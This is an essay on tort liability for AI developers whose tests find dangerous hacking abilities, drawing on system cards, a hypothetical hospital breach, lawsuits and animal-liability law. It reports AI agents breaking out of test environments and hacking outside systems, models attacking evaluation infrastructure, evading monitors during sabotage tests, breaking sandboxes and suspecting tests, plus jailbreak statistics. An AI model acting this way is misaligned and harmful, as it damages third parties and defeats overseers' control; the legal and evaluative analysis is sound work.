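# Developer liability for AI harms after a dangerous capability is found in testing

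## AI evaluations and tort liability: the basics

Developer liability for AI harms is a company's legal responsibility for damage that its AI model helps to cause. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. Large developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Sometimes they find one and release the model anyway, with protections they judge strong enough. If someone then suffers the kind of harm the tests pointed to, a court may have to decide how the developer's knowledge affects its liability.

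In the United States, whether a developer is liable for harm caused by its AI depends mainly on tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. Legislatures have begun to pass statutes on AI liability, but the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI development until regulation becomes much stronger.

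### How developers look for danger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to perform a task, such as breaking into a practice network. Testers often run it with some or all of the model's safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model does in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring it, or restricting who has access.

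OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly typical example of such testing. OpenAI began with public benchmarks, including one that tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra got full marks. OpenAI did not fully trust the result, because the model might have seen these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became known after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about.

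OpenAI's own experts then had the model attack a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no hints. It broke in after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to try the official release, which took it another 12 hours.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI had a pressing reason to run some in the summer of 2026, because AI agents working through one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that the company built in response. It used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in about half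 of the runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model can evidently be very good at hacking and still show no inclination, in testing, to break into systems it shouldn't. It is less certain how far that good behaviour carries over to other settings, and OpenAI expanded its caution on this point six days after publishing the system card.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. Much of this work consists of writing "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such percentages may measure only one layer of a developer's protections. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card, for instance, target the model alone, without the separate filters that OpenAI adds in public use.

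Outside tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the difference between one layer of safeguards and the whole stack. Before release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the separate biological filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. This happened in roughly the three weeks before the model's release on November 17, 2026, so OpenAI learned of the weak layer and changed it while it could still have held the model back.

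### Thresholds and system cards

A test score does not tell a company what to do next. Developers therefore set danger thresholds in advance, written levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, and its top level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
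- It can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad statement of the goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI put in this category. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. On September 1, it announced that it now believed the model had reached that level. Two days later it released the model, at first limiting the most advanced security work to a small group of testers.

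In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an experiment on a practice company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on.

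A Critical rating is a judgement based on mixed evidence, and testers of GPT-6 Astra got somewhat different results. Irregular, a security firm that examined the model before release, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Developers publish most of this in a system card, a report that accompanies the release of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, capability tests, safeguards and threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with the model and how. Developers also admit to problems in these cards. In the one for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concedes that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. In a later lawsuit, a system card is the developer's own dated, public statement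 of what it had found and what it had done about it.

### What tort law requires

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue in a civil court. Whoever sues is the plaintiff, and whoever they sue is the defendant. The two need not have had any dealings with each other. In the United States, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A business that has never bought an AI product can therefore sue an AI developer.

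Most such claims are for negligence, which is liability for harm that a defendant causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove each element of the claim to be more likely true than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. This is easiest to show for bodily injury and damage to property. Courts recognise narrower duties where the loss is purely financial or emotional.
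- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done in its place.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the sort of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place.
- **Harm.** The plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

Breach and causation would probably decide an AI case. To judge what was reasonable, courts look at expert advice, statutes and industry practice, and they treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations usually does not clear a defendant by itself. For causation, the plaintiff must show that the developer's breach caused the harm, so proving that a model was involved in an attack is not enough. The plaintiff must also identify something the developer should have done differently and show that it would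 have prevented the harm.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts confine it to a few categories, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. The law of defective products is partly strict, to a degree that varies from state to state. Under strict liability, a developer could show that its filters and monitoring were reasonable and still lose, though the plaintiff would still have to prove causation and harm. Much of the scholarship on AI liability favours some alternative to negligence, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models, partly because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses.

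A defendant who loses pays damages. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the plaintiff's losses, including medical bills, lost income, broken equipment, and usually pain and suffering. A court can add punitive damages to punish conduct such as consciously ignoring a known risk. Punitive damages are much rarer and depend directly on the defendant's state of mind.

### Fifty states and the Restatements

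Each of the 50 US states has its own tort law. Judges have made most of it case by case, but a state's legislature can change it by statute. Federal courts also hear tort cases, for example when the parties come from different states, but they generally apply state law. States differ widely on whether a gun manufacturer is liable for a mass shooting, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could divide in the same way over the misuse of AI.

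Lawyers use the Restatements as guides to judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, writes them as numbered rules with comments and short examples. A rule in a Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but courts often do. Most states, for example, adopted some form of the rule on sellers of defective products that the Institute published in 1965 as part of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Since the late 1990s the Institute has been replacing the Second with a Third, one part at a time. A state may follow the Second on one point and the Third on another, and the choice can decide a case where the two differ.

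The Restatements matter more than usual for AI because courts have so few AI precedents to follow. The first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models reached the courts only recently, and the alleged harms include suicides after conversations with chatbots, which are very different from a network intrusion. A judge with a hacking case would have to reason from rules that earlier courts made for dogs, explosives and machinery.

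### The hospital example

Suppose a developer tests its model by having it attack a practice network with the safeguards off, and the model breaks in on 6 of 20 runs. The developer repeats the test with the safeguards on, and the model breaks in on 0 of 20. The developer then releases the model with those safeguards on. Some months later, the model breaks into a hospital's network. The attack destroys equipment and delays treatment, and a patient is injured as a result. The hospital and the patient both sue.

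The numbers are invented, but evaluators do test the same model with and without safeguards, as SecureBio's work shows. The example also assumes that investigators can trace the attack to the model. This assumption favors the plaintiffs, because the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never find out that AI was involved.

The attack could come about in more than one way, and the developer's position may depend on which.

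**A user misuses the model.** Someone who wants to attack the hospital finds a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and tells the model to break in. In this case, another person's crime comes between the developer's conduct and the harm.

**The model acts on its own.** A user gives the model an ordinary task, such as collecting data on how well a treatment works. The model finds that the hospital holds useful records and breaks into its systems to get them. Neither the user nor the developer intended this. The developer's 40 test runs are less direct evidence about this scenario, because the testers told the model to attack in all of them.

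**The developer never ran the test.** The model and its safeguards are the same, and the attack happens in either of the ways just described. If tested with its safeguards off, the model would still have broken into the practice network about as often as before, but nobody at the company knew this.

OpenAI treats the first two, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, as separate routes to harm and designs safeguards against each. The third is harder to plan for, since a company that has not looked for a danger has no particular reason to guard against it.

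In which of these variants should the developer pay, and does having run the test help or hurt its position? The hospital's lawyers would show the jury the six break-ins as proof that the developer knew what its model could do. The developer's lawyers would respond with the 20 failures as proof that it took the danger seriously and dealt with it. If the developer never ran the test, neither side has any runs to show, so a company that expects to be sued might prefer not to test.

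## What a test result shows and when a developer counts as knowing it

The six break-ins in the hospital example are evidence of what the model can do to one practice network when its safeguards are off and a tester tells it to attack. But the hospital has to prove that the risk of the model breaking into a real network, in public use and with its safeguards on, was high enough that the developer should have acted on it. The developer's lawyers can contest each step from the test to that conclusion, as well as how much the developer knew.

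### From a test score to a risk

A model's capability to attack and its tendency to do so can differ, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. If a user misuses the model, capability is most of what matters, because the user intends the attack. If the model breaks in on its own, the hospital also needs evidence that the model tends to attack systems without being asked, and 40 runs in which it was told to attack do not provide that evidence.

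The figure of 6 in 20 is a rough guide to what could happen if every safeguard failed. It does not measure the risk in use, because the public never gets the version without safeguards.

The result with the safeguards on is closer to public use, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model's true success rate in this test is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. By the usual convention, a rate is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, if it would produce 20 straight failures at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^20 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139, so a model that breaks in on nearly 14% of attempts could have passed this test.

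The test still gives the developer good evidence that its safeguards have some effect, though poor evidence of how much. If they made no difference, the chance that all six break-ins would land in the half of the 40 runs without safeguards would be about 1%. To bring the upper limit on the break-in rate down from 14% to 1%, the developer would need 299 runs with no break-ins. Even 1% might be too high for a model with many users, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

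All this assumes that real attacks resemble the test runs, which is doubtful. Someone looking for a jailbreak keeps changing the prompt until something works, rather than sending the testers' prompt 100 times. Even thousands of clean runs are poor evidence about a sort of prompt the testers never tried.

Weak testing can also miss a capability entirely. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser in OpenAI's experiment, so OpenAI would have recorded that the model failed if it had set a 24-hour limit. Results also vary with the tester and the target. A developer with only Irregular's results for the same model would have seen less cause for concern than one with AISI's. A developer that relies on having found nothing needs to show how thoroughly it tested, including how much time the model had and whether the model's safeguards were off.

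Another problem with propensity evaluations is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). In AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

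A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave just as well when it doesn't. Developers could check by comparing runs with and without suspicion, but if the model suspects a test in 96% of cases, very few runs without suspicion are left to compare. Suspicion is less of a problem for capability results when the model succeeds, because a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the target was real. A failure is less conclusive, since a model that suspected a test might not have tried its best.

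In court, a reassuring propensity result would therefore carry less weight than an alarming capability result. A developer would also find it hard to argue that a good score proved its model would behave safely if it had written that propensity tests predict real behaviour imperfectly.

### Degrees of knowledge

If the hospital shows that the danger was real, it may still have to show that the developer knew of it, or is in the same legal position as if it had. Tort law recognises several degrees of knowledge, and section 12 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* separates the two that people most easily confuse, "reason to know" and "should know".

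| Degree | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The developer in fact knew | Its staff read the results and know that the model broke in on 6 of 20 runs |
| Reason to know | The developer held facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger | Its logs show the model repeatedly straying outside its tasks, but nobody drew the conclusion |
| Should have known | The developer would have found the danger by making the inquiries it owed to others | It never ran the test, though a careful developer would have |
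| Unknowable risk | No reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed the danger | The model uses a method that no available test could have brought out |

A defendant has reason to know something if the facts it has would lead a reasonably intelligent person to infer it, or to act as though it were true. Under Section 12, a defendant with "superior intelligence" must also draw the inferences that its own abilities allow. A large AI developer employs security experts, so a court could ask what those experts would have inferred from a log that most people couldn't interpret.

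Under the "reason to know" standard, a court asks what follows from the facts the defendant already had. Under the "should know" standard, it also counts facts that a reasonable person would have discovered while carrying out a duty owed to someone else. Only the second standard involves a duty to inquire, and if the defendant had no such duty, there are no further facts to count. A developer that never ran the test may therefore avoid liability under the first standard but be held liable under the second, if it owed the public a duty to test.

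Many of the cases that explain the difference concern sexual abuse and what a school or other organisation knew about one of its staff. In an important one, *Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), the Supreme Court of California interpreted a statute that gives victims longer to sue an organisation that "knew or had reason to know" of the abuse. The plaintiffs alleged abuse in a youth programme, and the court ruled for the city. It held that reason to know differs from actual knowledge but does not extend to whatever the defendant would have discovered by investigating. CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014), an article by lawyers advising on the defence of school districts, gives the example of a principal who could have secretly searched a teacher's desk or computer, but who is not liable under this standard for what she would have found there. The article advocates a test that suits its authors'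 clients, though its account of section 12 is sound.

Ambiguous signs may not be enough either. In *Federico v. Superior Court* (1997), which CLM also discusses, a teacher at a hairstyling school molested a student's child. The earlier signs included an unusually long handshake and a friendly pat on the shoulder. A California appeals court called this contact "ambiguous at worst" and held that it could not make the school liable. AI test logs can be ambiguous too. Suppose that in one of the 20 runs with safeguards on, the model listed some files outside the practice network and then went back to its task. The developer might have seen this as an ordinary mistake at the time, even though it would look like a warning after the attack on the hospital.

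It is less clear how probable a danger must be before a company has reason to know of it. *Contract Law and the Hand Formula* says that in contract law, a person can have reason to know something that is less than 50% likely if the probability is substantial enough. The article proposes setting that threshold with a formula from negligence law, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A tort court need not follow a contract rule. Still, section 12 covers facts that a reasonable person would act on as though they were true, and a sensible company might well plan around a 5% chance of a hospital break-in.

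Courts also disagree about what "reason to know" covers. In *Zdunek v. Thomas* (1934), the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted a contract-law definition wider than section 12's because it includes information that would lead a careful person to find out more. The court added that someone who closes their eyes to what is in front of them is treated as knowing what they would have seen. Under that approach, a court could treat a developer that stopped the test after two break-ins to avoid a worse number as if it had finished the test.

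Whether a risk was knowable depends on the date. A testing method that nobody had invented at release cannot show what the developer should have known then. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can usually add safeguards or withdraw the model after release, so the hospital could rely on anything the developer learned up to the day of the attack. AISI's December results came a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they cannot show what OpenAI knew at release, but they are relevant to its decision to keep offering the model.

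Developers often know only some of the relevant facts. In the hospital example, the developer actually knows that the model can break into a certain kind of network, but if it has done little red-teaming, it may not know how easily users can get past its filters. The hospital's lawyers would say the developer knew the model could hack into organisations, while the developer's lawyers would say it knew only of six successes against one practice network with the filters off. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, which helps the hospital, at least on misuse.

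### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know things only through the people who work for it, and the chief executive may never have seen the 40 test runs. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) mentions two doctrines that courts use to hold companies responsible for what their people do and intend. *Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs. The other doctrine treats the intent of senior officers as the company's own.

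Under the general American rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a company has notice of a fact if an employee or other agent knows it and the fact is material to that person's duties. There are exceptions, such as when the employee is acting against the company's interests. Test results are clearly material to the duties of a researcher whose job is to run hacking tests, so the developer in the hospital example counts as knowing about the six break-ins even if the researcher told nobody. The rule might not cover a salesperson who heard about them over lunch.

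The employee doesn't have to be senior. In a suit against the Diocese of Fresno, two plaintiffs who alleged abuse by a priest had to show that the diocese knew or had reason to know of it. They relied on circumstantial evidence that the priest's part-time housekeeper knew of the abuse and had failed in her duty as an employee to report it. In 2008 the California Court of Appeal reversed a judgment that had ended the case on this issue before trial. The decision shows that a plaintiff can try to prove an organisation's knowledge through a junior employee, though it did not establish that the diocese knew.

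Punitive damages can require knowledge among a company's senior people. Under California's statute, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have been involved in the misconduct or have approved it. A finding that never left the testing team might therefore support an ordinary negligence claim but not punitive damages. Danger thresholds like OpenAI's make that outcome less likely, because under them the most alarming results go to the people who decide on release.

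Sometimes no single employee knows enough. One team may know that the model can break into networks and another that a filter fails on certain prompts, but nobody has connected the two. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add up what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this where the plaintiff must prove intent or recklessness. The hospital might do better with this argument in an ordinary negligence claim, because it could also argue that a careful company would have made sure the two teams talked.

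A newer difficulty is that an AI system might run an evaluation overnight and record a dangerous result that no employee reads for a week. As Mukherjee and Chang point out, the law treats AI as property with no duties of its own, so it cannot be an employee whose knowledge passes to the company. But the record is on the company's servers, so a plaintiff could argue that the company held facts that gave it reason to know of the danger, or at least that it should have read the record. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents suing over their teenage son's suicide make a similar argument about automated flags on his chats.

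A developer counts as knowing an outside evaluator's finding once the evaluator reports it to the right people, as SecureBio did when it told OpenAI about the weak safeguards in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Before then, whether the developer counts as knowing depends on its relationship with the evaluator. A contractor that tests on the developer's behalf and has agreed to report its findings resembles an agent, so the developer might count as knowing a finding as soon as the contractor does. A government institute or university group working independently probably isn't an agent, but if it publishes its findings, a developer that fails to read them may still count as one that should have known.

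### How the evidence reaches a court

The hospital would begin with public sources, such as the system card, interviews with executives and, if the developer is publicly traded, its securities filings. If the case survives the developer's early attempts to have it dismissed, it moves into discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Plaintiffs usually get test logs and internal messages this way, except any that legal privilege protects.

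Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that it is true. A party's own statements are an exception when the other side uses them against it. In federal court, this covers an employee's statements about matters within their job, made while they held it. California is stricter and generally requires that the company authorised the person to speak for it. The hospital may not need an exception if it offers a statement only to show that the developer was warned. For example, a tester's message telling a manager that the model could break into hospitals would be a warning whether or not the tester was right.

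These sources vary in value. A system card is specific to one model and often contains numbers. A securities filing is usually much vaguer, because companies have a legal incentive to list everything that might go badly wrong. Executives' remarks can be vaguer still, and some are years older than the model in question.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 relies heavily on such remarks. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems do not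 reliably act as intended and know of no dependable way to control them. The nonprofits quote executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly. They also cite the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed two days before the lawsuit for a planned share offering. In it, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

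The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law for an injunction, a court order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. They do not seek damages. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an interference with the public's health or comfort. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned report on the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers. None of the plaintiffs claims to have been hacked in this way. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the harm they allege to themselves is having to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

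The executives' remarks would not help the hospital much. Amodei's 25% estimate concerns the future of AI in general, and a jury could not infer from it that a particular model was likely to break into a particular kind of network. The remarks are more useful to plaintiffs who want an injunction, because a claim for an injunction is about what the companies will do next.

The incidents in the complaint would be better evidence for a damages claim. The plaintiffs allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. They also allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these accounts are right, they are evidence of what models did in the real world without anyone asking them to,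 which the 40 test runs could not provide. A developer would have actual knowledge of a tendency in the models involved from the day it learned of the incidents. It is harder to say what the incidents show about a later model with different training.

State governments are making similar allegations. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its complaint that OpenAI pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and limits on self-improving models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

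Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit when they filed it, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By early December 2026, news coverage had not reported a ruling or a court response from any of the companies.

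## The rule for animals with known dangerous tendencies

Courts have long dealt with people who learn that an animal they keep is dangerous and keep it anyway. Animal law does not govern software, so a court that used it in an AI case would be reasoning by analogy. The analogy has some appeal because a model, like a dog, can do harm that its keeper never wanted or ordered. Under animal law, an owner's liability for a dog bite may depend on what the owner knew about the dog, but the owner's knowledge is irrelevant if the animal is a tiger.

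### Dogs and tigers

The modern rules owe a lot to *May v Burdett* (1846), an English case about a bite from a pet monkey. After losing at trial, the owner objected that the plaintiff had never accused him of failing to secure the animal. Lord Denman held that the claim was valid without that accusation. He described the basis of the claim as "the keeping the animal after knowledge of its mischievous propensities", a passage which the Massachusetts decision *Popplewell v. Pierce* (1852) quotes.

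On this view, precautions are no defence. The American judge Thomas Cooley, quoted in an old decision in the Caselaw Access Project, wrote that an owner who has notice that his dog attacks people and still keeps it takes on all the risks, even if he tries to prevent harm. The South Carolina Bar (2019) gives the same rule for owners who know of a dangerous tendency, even if they take the utmost care.

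Under the old English rule, as Mulheron explains in *Liability for animals* (2016), courts conclusively presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, but someone injured by a domestic animal had to prove that its keeper actually knew of the danger.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* drops the presumption and states two separate rules:

- **Wild animals (section 22).** The owner or possessor is strictly liable for physical harm that the animal causes. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.
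- **Other animals (section 23).** The owner or possessor is strictly liable if it knows or has reason to know that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency.

"Reason to know" has its usual narrow meaning here, so section 23 puts the keeper under no duty to investigate.

An animal's category does not depend on what its keeper believed. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), which Mulheron describes, a camel at a London zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The zoo presented expert evidence about camels around the world, and the court decided that camels are domestic. The visitor lost because the zoo did not know that this camel was dangerous.

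An individual animal's good character doesn't change its category either. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, as reported by ICLR, a tame Burmese circus elephant chased a dog that had barked at it and injured a woman in a fairground booth on the way. The circus was strictly liable because, according to Casebriefs' summary of the holding, the law treats an elephant as wild even if it is tame and trained.

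A judge could not derive a rule for AI directly from these cases, because strict liability is a range of specific doctrines with no single rule behind them, according to a Restatement note quoted by Simons (2009) in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. The plaintiff would have to persuade the court that a model is like an animal, and then that it is more like one kind of animal than the other.

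### A growl can be enough

A dog's owner can be liable for its first bite, so the rule's popular name, "one free bite", has never been quite accurate. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), an English judge said that liability required only that the owner had notice of earlier "symptoms of a disposition to bite mankind". Many American states have gone further and passed statutes that make owners liable for dog bites regardless of what they knew.

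The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, showed in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025) how little evidence the common-law rule can require. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing over a package when the householders' 70-pound dog slipped out and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. One of the owners testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. But two other postal workers swore that it regularly snarled and slammed into the windows as if trying to get at them, and that anyone at home would have noticed.

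No one had shown that the dog had bitten a person before. Lower courts dismissed the claim because the postal workers could not say whether the owners were home when the dog behaved aggressively. The Court of Appeals reversed, holding that growling, snapping or baring teeth can be enough to show a dangerous tendency, and that a jury could find the owners should have known about it.

The court also relied on two facts that have close parallels in AI development. The dog had fought with another dog during a short stay with a trainer, so behaviour under professional supervision counted. The owners also did not let strangers into the house, and did not explain whether this was because they were worried about the dog. A hospital's lawyers could make a similar point about a developer that at first gave only a small group access to a model's hacking abilities, because that restriction, though a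 sensible precaution, is evidence that the developer saw a danger.

New York's rule is wider than section 23 because it covers owners who "should have known" as well as those who had reason to know. But the evidence in *Flanders* was about the dog's behaviour in the owners' front window, and the court did not suggest that owners must test their dogs.

### New York's experiment

For almost 20 years, New York went unusually far in protecting owners who did not know their animals were dangerous. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a carpenter was repairing part of a dairy barn and did not know that a breeding bull roamed loose there. The bull charged and injured him. He argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, so the farm should have restrained this one or warned him. The Court of Appeals refused to infer from the general nature of bulls that the owner knew this one was dangerous. It also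 held that people injured by domestic animals could not sue the owner for negligence. They could sue only under strict liability, which required proof of the owner's knowledge.

Judges soon began making exceptions. In 2013 the Court of Appeals allowed a negligence claim over a cow that had wandered onto a road. In 2020 it held that a veterinary clinic could be negligent even without notice that a particular animal was vicious, because the clinic's staff had special knowledge of animal behaviour and were well placed to guard against aggression. The second exception fits AI developers fairly well, since a company that employs experts in how models go wrong has a weak claim to protection designed for ordinary pet owners.

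In *Flanders*, the court overruled the ban on negligence claims. One of its reasons was that the ban had given owners "little reason to familiarize themselves with any potential proclivities" that might lead an animal to cause harm. If owners are liable only for a danger they knew or should have known about, finding out more can make their legal position worse. Victims in New York can now rely on strict liability, negligence or both. Some 36 states expressly recognise negligence as a separate claim for injuries by animals, according to a 2015 count that the court thought was still accurate.

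### The English version

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the old strict-liability rules but kept their division of animals into two classes. A species counts as dangerous only if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown animals are normally likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it causes, with a few exceptions, such as when the victim was wholly at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk. In the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls said that this liability does not depend on fault or on whether the keeper knew the animal was dangerous.

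For every other species, section 2(2) sets three conditions, which in outline are:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood came from characteristics which animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics. The knowledge of a child in the keeper's household can also count.

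*Mirvahedy* concerned the second condition. Something frightened three horses so badly that they broke out of their field and ran for about a mile. One collided with a car on a main road, seriously injuring the driver. The owners had fenced the field adequately, so the driver's negligence claim failed. Any horse might bolt if frightened enough, and the court had to decide whether such ordinary behaviour could make the owners strictly liable.

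The House of Lords held by three votes to two that it could, the *New Law Journal* reports. Horses do not normally bolt, but they do in the particular circumstance of being badly alarmed, and that was enough. Lord Nicholls conceded, in a passage quoted in *Bodey v Hall* (on the National Archives site), that on this reading it is hard to think of dangerous behaviour that would not meet the condition.

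The American rule is narrower here, and the difference could matter for AI. Suppose that all advanced models occasionally break into other systems when they cannot finish a task any other way. A developer could argue under section 23 of the Restatement that this tendency is normal for the category and so triggers no strict liability. Under the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*, behaviour that is normal only when a model is stuck would trigger it. The American rule has the odd consequence that a danger may no longer lead to strict liability once every company's models share it, unless the court decides that the whole category is wild.

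Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reports a recent English claim by a rider who fell when a horse suddenly swerved. The judge noted 50 years of criticism of section 2 of the statute and would find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had. The claim failed. A plaintiff may face a similar problem with a model, because the logs can show what it did without showing what triggered it.

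### Robots, agents and animals

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that the law should treat semi-autonomous robots like domesticated animals. The comparison is attractive for machines that people own and supervise but do not control from moment to moment. It is less clear that the most capable AI systems should be treated like domesticated animals.

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, a short essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) suggested dividing machines the way the law divides animals. Particularly risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, might count as wild, and systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record might count as domestic. Scherer did not say how to classify a system that is neither obviously risky nor proven safe. If courts treated it as wild until its developer showed otherwise, the developer would have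 a reason to test it, whereas a developer whose system was presumed domestic might do better not to test.

A more recent paper, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), is mainly about crimes in which AI agents hire people to do physical tasks, but it also sketches a new law based on the English Animals Act. Under this law, the user would be the agent's keeper and would be strictly liable for harm if they knew that the agent belonged to a "dangerous species", for instance because it lacked safeguards.

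Both choices are questionable. The Act defines a keeper as someone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. A developer that runs a model on its own servers fits that definition better than a user who sends the model instructions, although someone who downloads a model and runs it might well be a keeper. Krook also requires knowledge, which the Act's rule for dangerous species does not, so the proposal works much more like the dog rule than the tiger rule it is named after. As Krook acknowledges, a user whose agent had never behaved dangerously before would probably lack that knowledge and so would not be liable.

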